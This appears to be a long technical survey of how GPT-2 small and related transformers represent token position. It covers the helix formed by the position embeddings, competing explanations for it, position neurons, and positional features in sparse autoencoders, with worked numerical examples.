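A pressure for stable length also favours circles over a helix. Position vectors made only of circles around the origin have constant length, because $\cos^2\omega t + \sin^2\omega t = 1$ for every pair. Adding an axis makes the length vary. In the idealised helix, centred on the origin, it grows from 10 in the middle to 11.2 at the ends. This change is mild enough to be compatible with what Gibson measured, so the two descriptions don't conflict. But a pressure for stable length can explain only why the axis is short. And since the measurements come from trained models, they don't show that LayerNorm caused the stability. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models with and without LayerNorm.

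Farrell's post *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* examines a much smaller model than GPT-2, a two-layer transformer without MLPs from the interpretability library TransformerLens. Its position embeddings also form a helix, so a helix can form without MLPs or twelve layers. Their dot products fall with distance and then oscillate, and their lengths decrease over the earliest positions and then level off. As in GPT-2, position 0 behaves differently from its neighbours, and position 1,023 lies near the centre of the PCA plot. Farrell suggests that the helix lets the query and key matrices shift attention by a few positions in the same way everywhere, but did not test this by changing the training.

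### Word statistics

Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, starts from the text. Some words are more common at the beginning of a text than in the middle, so each position $i$ has its own distribution of words $\mu_i$. The Hellinger distance measures how much two of these distributions differ:

$$d_H(\mu_i,\mu_j) = \Bigl(\sum_v\bigl(\sqrt{\mu_i(v)}-\sqrt{\mu_j(v)}\bigr)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}$$

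In this theory, an encoding is optimal if the distance between any two position vectors equals the Hellinger distance between the word distributions at those positions. Classical multidimensional scaling, which reconstructs points from their pairwise distances, comes as close to this as possible. It squares the distances, centres the table by subtracting row and column means, and uses the leading eigenvectors as coordinates. If the Hellinger distance depends only on the offset, the centred table is nearly Toeplitz, and the earlier derivation again produces waves.

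Cirrincione also proves that a transformer without a position signal cannot solve any task that depends on word order. Like the proof by Dufter and colleagues, this one leaves out the causal mask, so it doesn't apply to GPT-2.

The evidence for the optimal encoding doesn't come from GPT-2 either. One test used 5,000 artificial sequences of 32 tokens, with different word distributions at the beginning, middle and end. The optimal encoding reproduced the distances almost perfectly, with an error of 0.009, compared with 2.248 for fixed sine and cosine waves. This confirms that the method works on data with strong positional differences. Cirrincione also tested a trained model, comparing BERT's position embeddings with the word statistics of short film-review excerpts. The correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.168. This is weak support for the theory, but it isn't strong evidence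 against it, because BERT had learned its embeddings mostly from other text.

GPT-2 is harder for the theory to explain. If training windows start at arbitrary points in a long stream of text, almost the same mixture of words appears at positions 400 and 700. The Hellinger distance between the two distributions is then close to zero, and the optimal encoding would put nearly all the middle positions in the same place. But GPT-2 spreads them out along the helix. The theory might better explain why the first 100 positions are widely spaced in OpenAI's models, if many training windows began at the start of a document.

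The predicted order of the distances is also wrong. Cirrincione conjectures that if word distributions differ more between positions that are further apart, the learned vectors for those positions are also further apart, and proves this for a simplified form of training in which the attention matrix hardly changes. In a helix of more than one turn, the distance between vectors does not always grow with the distance between positions. In the idealised example, the vector for position 100 is 20.2 away from the vector for position 356, but only 5.1 away from the vector for position 612.

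Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) propose a related theory for words in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They show that how often two months appear together in text depends on the interval between them, and derive from this that the vectors for the months form a circle. The prediction matches both simple word embeddings and large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries, including that of a sphere for objects in the night sky.

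This theory doesn't transfer directly to positions, because every full training window contains each position exactly once, so all pairs of positions occur together equally often. One could replace co-occurrence with how much the word at one position helps to predict the word at another, which presumably declines with distance. But positions have two ends, like historical years and unlike months. For sequences with two ends, when the relation fades exponentially with distance, Karkada and colleagues derive single waves instead of sine and cosine pairs, and the slowest wave is the strongest. GPT-2's waves of about two cycles don't follow that pattern.

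### Waves that PCA creates

Statisticians have known for decades that PCA and related methods turn ordered data into curves. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied votes in the 2005 United States House of Representatives. Their plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party, although their model of the votes needs only a straight line from left to right within each party. They proved that the bend comes from the method when similarity fades exponentially with distance. For $n$ evenly spaced points, the first two components are then approximately

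$$\sin\bigl(3.67(i/n-\tfrac12)\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\bigl(6.39(i/n-\tfrac12)\bigr)$$

*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses the same hazard in neuroscience, where smooth signals yield oscillating components even if nothing in the brain oscillates. In population genetics, researchers had interpreted waves on maps of human genetic variation as traces of migrations, but PCA produces similar waves whenever data vary smoothly over space.

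*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows that even a random walk produces waves. Over $n$ steps in many dimensions, the $k$-th principal component follows $\cos(\pi kt/n)$, where $t$ is the step. Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure that two oscillations at right angles draw. A comment on the post *the purposeful drunkard* puts the first component's share of the variance at $6/\pi^2$, or 61%, and the later shares fall as $1/k^2$. Both cases can be compared with GPT-2 small. The shares in the second row follow from the eigenvalue formula of Diaconis and colleagues.

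| Data | First three components | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | waves of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 cycles | 61%, 15% and 7% |
| Exponentially fading similarity | waves of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 cycles | 52%, 18% and 8% |
| GPT-2 small | a slope and a pair of waves of about two cycles | about 90% together |

The comparison weakens some of the evidence for the helix. Three directions would capture about 80% of the variance of ordinary smooth curves, so the 90% they capture in GPT-2 small is less remarkable than it sounds. The pattern that Ning and colleagues traced through six components is also unsurprising, because any smooth curve produces a regular pattern in all six.

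But PCA can't have created the rotation. In the two artificial cases every component has a different frequency, whereas a circle needs two components of the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. The waves are also visible without PCA in single channels of $W_{pos}$, while a single coordinate of a random walk has no regular wave. Luo and Love's plots of similarity against distance, also made without PCA, show the wave in every size of GPT-2. The objection also doesn't explain why $W_{pos}$ is smooth, and that smoothness had to come from training.

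### Channels, turns and exceptions

None of these explanations shows why position is concentrated in a few channels. They all rely on dot products, distances or lengths, which don't change when the whole 768-dimensional space is rotated. For any such rotation $Q$, $(W_{pos}Q)(W_{pos}Q)^T = W_{pos}W_{pos}^T$, so a table that spread the helix evenly over all 768 channels would have the same $P$ and the same PCA plot. The cause must be something that treats channels individually. LayerNorm's gains do this, as do optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter, but neither has an established link to the sparse channels.

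The number of turns is also unexplained. The Toeplitz argument allows any frequency, and saying that $g$ is strongest at two turns only restates the observation. A limit on length favours a coiled curve but doesn't determine how tightly it coils. In the simulation by Gurnee and colleagues, the number of ripples depends on the zone of attraction and the number of dimensions, and nobody has derived either for GPT-2.

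The explanations above also predict a regular wave in models that lack one, such as most sizes of OPT and the models with GPT-2 small's architecture that Luo and Love studied. Relative distance matters in these models too, and they also have to fit many positions into vectors of limited length. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) suggests that the way a model combines position with content makes a difference. In an encoder that keeps the two separate and reserves 48 dimensions for position, two components account for 94.1% of the variance of the learned position embeddings, almost all of it in slow waves. In the baseline encoder, the first two components account for only 23.4% and consist mainly of fast waves. GPT-2 small has no such partition, but training largely confined its position signal to about 40 channels, which may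 have had a similar effect.

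## Position in the activations of later layers

Measuring the positional component beyond layer 0 requires running the model, not just reading its weights. One has to record the residual stream at many positions and remove the part that comes from the words. The simplest way to do this is to use a prompt that repeats a single word.

### One token, 1,024 times

One can estimate how activations at a given layer vary with position by filling all 1,024 positions with a single token, such as "hello". The residual stream at that layer then gives 1,024 vectors of 768 numbers. Subtracting their average from each vector removes whatever "hello" contributes equally at every position and leaves the part that varies with position. Repeating this with 100 different tokens and averaging the results gives a more careful estimate, though the choice of token makes very little difference.

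Before layer 0, this procedure returns the position embeddings themselves, less their mean, because the stream is $e + p_i$ with the same $e$ everywhere. Attention in layer 0 hardly disturbs the separation. All the values share the same word part, so the word part of a head's output is the same whatever the attention weights are. (LayerNorm's division depends slightly on position, so this is only approximately true.)

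At layer 2 the vectors again form a helix, in nearly the same three-dimensional space as the original. The three leading directions of each set of vectors span a space, and the three principal angles between the two spaces are 8, 9 and 10 degrees. All three would be 0 if the spaces coincided and 90 if they were perpendicular. At the measured angles, a vector from one space keeps at least 97% of its squared length when projected onto the other.

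The two curves nevertheless differ, because the same three dimensions can contain many helices. Suppose layers 0 and 1 only rotated the circle of the idealised helix by 90 degrees. The subspace would stay the same, but with one turn every 512 positions, position 100 would move to the angle where position 228 used to be. Reading positions from the layer-2 stream with the original table would then give answers that are off by 128 tokens. So a small angle between subspaces does not justify reusing $W_{pos}$ in later layers. The later vectors also have only about a third as many entries far from zero as the original embeddings, and it is unclear why.

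### Splitting activations into four parts

A thousand hellos in a row is a strange input, and GPT-2 might treat position differently in ordinary text. Jiajun Song and Yiqiao Zhong use natural text in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. They run the model on many texts of equal length and write the vector at position $t$ of text $c$, at a given layer, as

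$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The positional component $\mathrm{pos}_t$, which Song and Zhong call the positional basis, is the average of the vectors at position $t$ over all texts, minus $\mu$. Similarly, $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average of the vectors in text $c$ over all positions, minus $\mu$. The remainder is what is left of each vector after subtracting these three parts. A two-way analysis of variance uses the same split. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) applies the same averaging to other models.

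The following table works through one channel, with two texts and three positions.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 10 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Text B | 4 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Average at the position | 7 | 10 | 13 | 10 |

The global mean is 10. Subtracting it from the bottom row gives a positional component of −3, 0 and 3, and subtracting it from the last column gives a context part of 2 for text A and −2 for text B. At position 3 of text A, the three parts add up to 10 + 3 + 2 = 15. The recorded value is 16, so the remainder is 1. The average rises steadily with position, although text A is flat at first and text B is flat at the end.

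With only two real texts, most of that average would be noise. Song and Zhong averaged over 6,400 texts, which shrinks random differences between texts to about 1/80 of their size in a single text. Each text was 512 tokens long, half of GPT-2's window, and they left out position 0 because its vector distorts the measurements.

An average over natural text also includes whatever tends to occur at a position, and adding more texts doesn't fix this. If many texts begin with a headline, the capitals and proper names at the start become part of $\mathrm{pos}_t$, even though they don't come from the position embeddings. The repeated-token prompt avoids this problem. Song and Zhong also repeated the analysis on code from GitHub, which opens quite differently from a web page, and found a positional component of much the same shape. Averaging doesn't produce a smooth curve by itself, either. When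 they applied the procedure to a small transformer trained on written-out additions, the positional component was jagged.

### What happens to the component from layer to layer

Song and Zhong measured the component before layer 0 and after each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. The rank in the table below is an estimate of how many directions stand out from the noise. The last two columns give what they call the relative norm.

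| Layers passed | Rank, web text | Relative norm, web text | Relative norm, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.986 | 0.812 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.974 | 0.489 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.841 | 0.442 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.631 | 0.386 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.480 | 0.303 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.075 | 0.123 |

The positional component stays within 9 to 15 of the 768 dimensions throughout. That count overstates how spread out the component is, because in most layers a single direction holds about half of its total squared size. The stable rank, which is the total squared size divided by the squared size along the strongest direction, is near 2 in those layers.

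The relative norm compares the strongest direction of the positional component with the strongest direction of everything in the stream except the global mean. A value of 0.98 therefore means that the direction in which the stream varies most is almost purely positional, not that position makes up 98% of the stream. If position had size 10 along one direction and the words had size 5 along each of 700 others, the relative norm would be about 1, but position would account for only 0.6% of the total squared size.

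Under that reading, position dominates the leading direction through the first eight layers on web text, then declines quickly. On code the decline starts after the third layer, so where it starts depends on the text as well as the model. Song and Zhong note that the principal components of the positional part grow dramatically from layer to layer, so over much of the network position declines only relative to the word signal, which grows faster.

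Position nearly disappears at the end, plausibly because the last vector only has to predict the next token. Song and Zhong suggest that the model no longer needs position there. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* finds a similar drop in an encoder with absolute position embeddings, using a probe, a small model trained to read the position from the activations. The probe explains 82% of the variance in position in the second-to-last layer and less than half as much in the last. Through further experiments, the paper traces at least part of the drop to the training objective.

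### Slow waves, mostly separate from the text

To test how smooth the component is, Song and Zhong computed the cosine similarity between every pair of positions and expressed the resulting table as a sum of waves. Waves of at most one and a half cycles over the 512 positions account for about 95% of the table, and waves of at most five cycles for 99.7%. The slow rotation in $W_{pos}$ makes about two cycles over 1,024 positions, so it would look much like this over 512. Song and Zhong also prove that if the similarities vary smoothly with position, a few slow waves must reproduce them closely, so the low rank and low frequency are not independent findings.

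Song and Zhong argue that the persistence of this shape can't be fully explained by the position embedding remaining in the residual stream. On a sequence of random tokens, the average length of the stream's vectors grew about elevenfold in layer 0 and 110-fold by the end, and the cosine similarity between the vectors before layer 0 and those in any later layer was close to zero. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they compared whole vectors. If layer 0 added the same large vector at every position, lengths would jump and cosine similarities would fall to near zero, but the positional component would be unchanged. The small angles at layer 2 suggest that much of the original subspace survives, and the changed helix suggests that the layers also rewrite what is in it.

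The context part instead groups texts by document, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44 within a group and 0.10 between groups. Its similarity to the positional component is only 0.051 on web text and 0.039 on Wikipedia text, below the value of about 0.1 that Song and Zhong give for random vectors. The separation between words and positions in GPT-2's two input tables therefore has a counterpart in later layers, but this counterpart concerns the average of a text. The remainder, which includes information about individual tokens, is not negligible, and Song and Zhong did not study it in detail.

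With a positional component for every layer, the four-term expansion can be applied beyond layer 0. $\mathrm{pos}_t$ replaces the position embedding, and the context part plus the remainder replaces the word. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position-position term is largest at the current token for over 80% of positions. Because the component is smooth, nearby tokens also score highly, which Song and Zhong propose as a reason why so much attention is local. They had to add the global mean to the positional component to get this result, so part of the preference comes from a constant vector, much like the query bias in layer 0. A peak at the current token may also be too small to matter, as in head 1 of layer 0. In the heads they plotted, the position-position term dominates where attention goes to neighbouring tokens, and the content-content term dominates where it goes to an identical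 token or to the token that followed it.

Ning and colleagues made a visual check on a different kind of text, 128 passages of 1,024 tokens from books published before 1919. They name GPT-2 Large as their model but describe 12 layers, which is the depth of GPT-2 small. The average over passages traces a wavy curve in every layer. For their six-component plots, they scaled each vector to length 1 and averaged over both passages and layers 2 to 8, and the helix was still clearly visible. The curves in these layers must therefore be roughly aligned, because averaging would have erased the pattern if each layer rotated the circle by a large and different angle.

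Scaling the vectors to length 1 also made it possible to keep position 0 in the analysis, whose vector is otherwise so long that it hides everything else. When each token in the vocabulary is fed to the model alone, at position 0, the vectors are on average very long in the middle layers and much shorter in the first and last ones.

### A second position code

These averages can't show whether the model uses the component, so testing that requires removing it and measuring how the predictions change.

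Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found five attention heads in GPT-2 small, four in layer 1 and one in layer 2, whose output for a given token varies almost entirely with position. A linear function of the row of $W_{pos}$ for the current position accounts for 61% to 67% of that variation, so the heads appear to be copying the position embedding in another form. Their output lies mostly in new directions. Ten directions capture 99.8% of the variance of the position embeddings for positions 8 to 191, but only 0.2% to 18.8% of the heads' positional output falls within them.

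The researchers then removed a 20-dimensional subspace from the five heads and left the original embedding in the stream. This subspace captures 88% of the variance in the heads' combined positional output. Removing it raised the next-token loss by 0.0117. Removing the same subspace from other layer-1 heads raised the loss by 0.0003, and removing a random subspace of equal size from the five heads raised it by 0.0011. The loss rose most for tokens inside numbers, by 0.028, and did not rise for tokens that continue a word. The effects are small but clearly larger than those of the controls, and they show that later layers use a position signal that the embedding table does not supply. Attention patterns changed most in layer 2.

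This is hard to reconcile with the angles of 8 to 10 degrees. Adler and colleagues report that each head's positional output is about 1 to 1.9 times as large as the position embedding's own variation. Adding a second code of the same size as the helix, at right angles to it, would tilt the leading directions by 45 degrees. A tilt of 10 degrees corresponds to a perpendicular addition only about a sixth as large as the helix. Growth of the helix may explain the discrepancy. Adler and colleagues compare the heads' output with the original table, whereas the angles describe the stream at layer 2, where the helix may already be several times larger. Their comparison also covers fewer than 200 positions, while the angles cover all 1,024. Measuring both over the same range would show whether the results conflict.

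### Position neurons

The positional component is a pattern spread over many channels, but single neurons also track position. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such position neurons in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use ReLU, so each one is either exactly zero or active. For each neuron, let $f_t$ be the share of texts in which it is active at position $t$, and $f$ its overall share. The mutual information between activity and position is

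$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left[f_t\log\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

$I$ is zero if the neuron is equally active at every position, and grows as position predicts activity better. Voita and colleagues used texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics exercises and program code, and counted a neuron as positional if $I$ exceeded 0.05.

Some hypothetical neurons illustrate what this threshold lets through, with scores calculated using natural logarithms. A neuron that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second scores 0.69. One that is active 70% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second scores 0.08 and passes, although the text clearly influences it too. With 60% and 40%, the score is 0.02, which is too low to pass. The threshold also excludes some neurons that depend only on position. A neuron that is active at exactly the first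 ten positions scores 0.03, because it is inactive at almost every position.

Many of the neurons that pass are either on or off depending on position. Some oscillate, meaning that they are active in several separate ranges of positions and inactive in between, and their pattern is the same for encyclopedia articles and for code. Others are active only before or only after a certain point. In layer 1 of the 125-million-parameter model, ten strongly oscillating neurons have similar ranges, each shifted relative to the next, and together they cover all positions with none redundant. Overlapping ranges mark position efficiently. For example, if one neuron is active from position 0 to 1,023 and another from 512 to 1,535, the two distinguish four ranges: only the first is active from 0 to 511, both from 512 to 1,023, only the second from 1,024 to 1,535, and neither from 1,536 on.

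The oscillating neurons are the most common type of position neuron in OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models have none. In the 66-billion-parameter model, most position neurons depend less sharply on position. Each has some positions where it is always silent or some where it is always active, but not both. Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on absolute position, even though every OPT model receives it in the same way.

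Training length also matters. Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter model and found strong position neurons after 50,000 batches, but oscillating ones only after 300,000. A version without position embeddings also developed position neurons, but none that oscillated. A model can therefore learn roughly how far along a token is without any position signal at the input, but the finer code seems to need one. OPT's 125-million-parameter model has oscillating neurons even though its position embeddings lack the regular wave found in GPT-2's, so the finer code doesn't seem to need a helix.

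Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied the same kind of test to GPT-2. They used versions retrained at Stanford, five small and five medium models, which within each size differ only in their random starting values. They were mainly looking for universal neurons, those with a close counterpart in the other four models. Comparing activations over 100 million tokens, they found that 4.16% of the neurons in one small model qualify, or about 1,530 of 36,864, and 1,253 of 98,304 in one medium model. These universal neurons include position neurons with a variety of patterns, concentrated in layers 0 to 2. They show 20 position neurons from the small model in addition to their main examples but give no total. Since the same neurons recur in separately trained models, they are unlikely to be accidents of a single run. The number in OpenAI's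 own weights may differ, because the position embeddings of the two sets of models differ in their details.

The weights of layer 0 are compatible with a few such neurons, even though its MLP as a whole hardly responds to position. It is less clear what GPT-2 needs them for, since training could have put the same output straight into the position embeddings, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. The mutual-information test can't answer this because it only measures when a neuron is active, not what its output does. Voita and colleagues examined the output vectors of the strong position neurons in OPT and found that they don't seem to favour any meaningful set of next words. If the neurons affect the predictions, they probably do so through later heads and MLPs that respond to position.

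## Positional features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions instead of using the model's existing neurons, and some of these directions may represent position more cleanly than any neuron does. In *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) looked for such features at the input to layer 0, the simplest place in GPT-2 small. They spent a few days on one autoencoder, but the setting is simple enough that basic arithmetic explains much of what they found.

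The autoencoder is one of twelve that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 small's residual stream. According to *GPT2 Small SAEs*, each was trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText and has 24,576 features, or 32 for every dimension of the stream. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of autoencoder features, lists a context size of 128 for the layer-0 autoencoder in its entry *0-RES-JB*, so that autoencoder was trained on only the first 128 of GPT-2's 1,024 positions.

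Researchers usually judge a feature from a sample of texts, and may miss the rare inputs on which it behaves differently. At layer 0, they can run the encoder on every possible input, because each one is the sum of one of 50,257 token vectors and one of 128 position embeddings, which makes 6,432,896 inputs in total.

### The position score

To find positional features in this full list, Chughtai and Lau averaged each feature's activation over all tokens at each position and took the highest of the 128 averages. With $f_k$ for the activation of feature $k$, the position score is

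$$s_k = \max_i\; \frac{1}{50{,}257}\sum_{t} f_k(e_t + p_i)$$

where $t$ runs over the vocabulary and $i$ over the positions. A feature that responds with strength 4 to every token at positions 30 to 40 scores 4. A feature that responds with strength 40 to a single token, wherever it stands, scores 0.0008.

The score alone doesn't show that a feature depends on position, because a feature that responds with strength 4 to every input would also score 4. The activations have to be checked too, and for many of the high-scoring features they vary with position and hardly at all between tokens. A stricter measure would be the share of a feature's variance that position explains, which would be near 100% for a positional feature, near 0% for a token feature, and in between for a mixture.

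The scores drop off quickly after about 50 features, or 0.2% of the dictionary, but this count is approximate because there is no sharp cutoff. The average weights every token in the vocabulary equally, however rare, so it describes the autoencoder's possible inputs rather than ordinary text.

### Ranges of positions

Most positional features are active over one short range of positions, and together these ranges cover all 128. Each of the first few positions has at least one feature to itself, and some have several, while later positions share features. The position embeddings are similarly uneven, with the earliest ones spaced furthest apart.

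Before the ReLU, the activation of feature $k$ is a plain sum:

$$w_k\cdot e_t + w_k\cdot p_i + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the feature's encoder direction and $b_k$ is its bias. In a positional feature, the middle term is almost a sine wave in $i$, as expected from the dot product of a fixed direction with points on a helix. The bias lowers the wave so that only one crest within the 128 positions is above zero, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero.

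The large, slow rotation in GPT-2's table is poorly suited to this, because in the idealised helix the wave falls by less than 1% within ten positions of its crest. Faster components of the table probably contribute most. The autoencoder's data also came mainly from the first 100 positions, which deviate from the helix, so its features may reflect those positions more than the regular curve.

Chughtai and Lau expected each feature to respond to either the token or the position, not both. In their note, they first described the two groups of features as entirely disjoint, and later as "(almost)" entirely disjoint. The autoencoder recovered a division that exists in its input, but this was an easy case because token and position embeddings in GPT-2 small already vary along nearly separate directions.

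The separation between positional and token information in layer 0 was not expected to last in later layers, where attention mixes the two. Layer 0 also has unusual token features. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) finds that features for a single vocabulary item are concentrated in that layer, and that GPT-2 small has a sharp transition in its early layers.

### Fewer features than positions

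The autoencoder has about 50 positional features for 128 positions because neighbouring position embeddings are almost parallel. On the circle of the idealised helix, using the direction of position 40 to describe position 41 loses 0.015% of the squared length, and using it to describe position 50 loses 1.5%. A separate feature for every position would therefore improve the reconstruction very little.

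The classic sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations, doesn't discourage near-duplicate features, because two identical features at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength. On a circle, extra features lower the penalty. Suppose the features point in evenly spaced directions, an angle $\alpha$ apart, and the decoder rebuilds each point on a circle of radius 1 exactly from the two nearest features. The average total activation is then $2\tan(\alpha/2)/\alpha$, which falls as $\alpha$ shrinks.

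| Features around the circle | Angle between neighbours | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.273 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.055 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 |
| 48 | 7.5° | 1.001 |

Doubling the number of positional features from 4 to 8 saves a lot, but doubling it from 24 to 48 saves less than half a percent. The vocabulary has twice as many tokens as the dictionary has features, so at some point another feature is more useful for representing tokens than position.

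Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that the loss of autoencoders trained on points from a circle kept falling slightly as more features divided the circle into smaller arcs, and levelled off only after dozens of features. A manifold is, loosely, a smooth curve or surface on which the vectors for a continuous quantity lie, such as GPT-2's helix.

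Michaud and colleagues worry that common manifolds could take up features that an autoencoder needs for rarer things. In their model, the autoencoder distributes its features so as to minimise

$$\sum_j p_j\,L_j(n_j)$$

where $p_j$ is how often item $j$ occurs and $L_j(n_j)$ is the loss that remains when $n_j$ features describe it. In one simulation with a single very common manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million distinct items.

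Position is present at every token, yet it takes up only about 50 features here. One reason is that the curve consists of separate points. With 128 positions in training, one feature per position would describe each point exactly, and more features would not improve the description. Michaud and colleagues' model also applies only loosely to position, because they assume that each item is rare.

Two related experiments give reason to doubt that the number of positional features grows steadily with dictionary size. Steady growth might be expected because larger dictionaries often replace a broad feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Position seems to be a good test case for feature splitting because its value is known exactly.

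Farrell's *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* trains autoencoders on the queries and keys of single heads. In a previous-token head of a two-layer model, a 256-feature dictionary covered more than 120 of the 128 positions, and most of these positional features were specific to one position. In head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small, also a previous-token head, each feature was spread over 10 to 20 positions. Only positions 0 and 1, and sometimes one or two others, had clear features of their own. Farrell tried dictionaries of 128 to 16,384 features, but none produced sharper features.

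Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 10 million features and found only ten that track the number of characters in a line, for counts from 1 to 150. Their probes for this count had a typical error of 5 characters, so features much narrower than that would mostly have responded to noise. GPT-2's input position embeddings contain no noise, which may be why features can be narrower there. How finely a curve splits into features seems to depend on how precisely the model represents it, as well as on the dictionary's size.

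### What a list of ranges leaves out

Fifty labels such as "active around positions 60 to 75" can each be accurate without showing that the ranges follow one another along a helix, or which distant positions have similar vectors. That information is in the directions of the decoder matrix.

Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax". They describe the character count both as a list of which of the ten features are active, usually two at a time, and as a point on a curve in six dimensions. The reconstruction from the ten features follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's own direction. Features for larger counts cover wider ranges, much as GPT-2's later positions have to share features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a similar spiral for character counts in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, but only in layers 18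 to 22, much later than in Claude.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an autoencoder can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the whole manifold and is active everywhere on it. In shattering, each feature covers its own region of the manifold, with little overlap. In dilution, many redundant features overlap, and no small group of them is enough to represent the manifold. They trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution.

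A sparse autoencoder would need about six features to capture the three main directions of GPT-2's helix, because feature activations can't be negative and each direction needs a separate feature for each side. The sparsity penalty discourages this solution. In the table above, the penalty is 27% higher for four features around a circle than for a fine division. The positional features at layer 0 are much closer to shattering than to the six-feature solution, though neighbouring ranges overlap somewhat.

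*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* compares how Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models represent bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric magnitude. Features divide a one-dimensional curve into ranges only where the model can compute the quantity locally from the token. Where it has to combine information from several positions, the representations are higher-dimensional or incoherent. GPT-2's input at each token already includes the token's position, so layer 0 is about the most favourable case for finding features that divide position into ranges.

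If the curve matters more than its individual features, we need a way to find which features belong together. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) grouped features whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity, and found circles for days of the week, months and years in Bloom's autoencoders for layer 7 of GPT-2 small. But cosine similarity failed to recover known groups in tests by Bhalla and colleagues, where statistics on which features are active together worked better. Cosine similarity may be enough for position at layer 0, where neighbouring vectors are nearly parallel, but it could miss that distant parts of the helix belong to the same curve.

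The exact ranges found by one autoencoder may be partly arbitrary, because shifting all of them by three positions would describe the curve about equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such equivalent solutions explain why dictionaries differ between training runs. In *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, two dictionaries of 12,288 features, trained identically except for the random seed, shared about 55% of their features. Retraining Bloom's autoencoder would probably move the boundaries of the 50 ranges and might change their number, but the curve would stay the same because it comes from GPT-2 itself.

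### Past the training length

Bloom's autoencoder works well on the first 128 positions but fails badly after them, where its reconstruction error rises far above that of a random vector of similar length. For an activation $x$, an output of zero would give a squared error of $|x|^2$, and a random vector of the right length would give about $2|x|^2$. The autoencoder must therefore be adding wrong content, not just omitting the unfamiliar position.

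Part of that content comes from the positional features. Late in a text, features for much earlier positions become active again, so the dictionary represents position 600, for example, as if it were one of the first 128. This is probably because each feature's activation before the ReLU is a wave across positions. Training limited each wave to one crest above zero in the first 128 positions but didn't constrain it after that, so it rises above zero again later in the text.

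Token features also become unreliable past the training length. Their activations, stable until then, become noisy, and the features start to respond to unrelated tokens. For example, one feature for arrows such as "->" also responds to the fragment "leep" late in a text.

This can happen even if the feature is unrelated to position. Suppose the arrow feature has a bias of −2, and its encoder direction gives 5 for an arrow and at most 1 for any other token. If the position term stays near 0 throughout training, the feature's activation is about 3 on arrows and 0 on all other tokens. If the position term rises to 2 at some later position, a non-arrow token that gives 1 now activates the feature at 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. Training did not push the encoder to ignore directions along which its data hardly varied, and the regular part of the helix, after the first 100 positions, varies along different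 directions than the first part does.

The other autoencoders in Bloom's set also perform worse on longer texts. On texts of 1,024 tokens, their errors and the number of active features rise sharply after position 128, most severely in layers 1 to 4. The last layers are less affected, and in some cases the rise doesn't start until about position 200.

It is less clear that position explains the failures in these later layers. The vectors entering layer 0 are about a tenth as long as those in any later layer, so the original position embedding is only a small part of what the later autoencoders must reconstruct. But Song and Zhong found that the positional component grows dramatically from layer to layer. The later autoencoders may therefore receive a large, unfamiliar position signal even if little of it comes directly from $W_{pos}$.

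### Rotary models and longer texts

If unfamiliar position embeddings cause the failure, autoencoders for rotary models should mostly avoid it. Early experience with Pythia, a family of rotary models from EleutherAI, reportedly fits this prediction, but that claim came without measurements.

A proper test applies such autoencoders to longer texts than they were trained on. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) trained autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, another rotary model, on documents cut to 1,024 tokens and included longer contexts in its evaluation.

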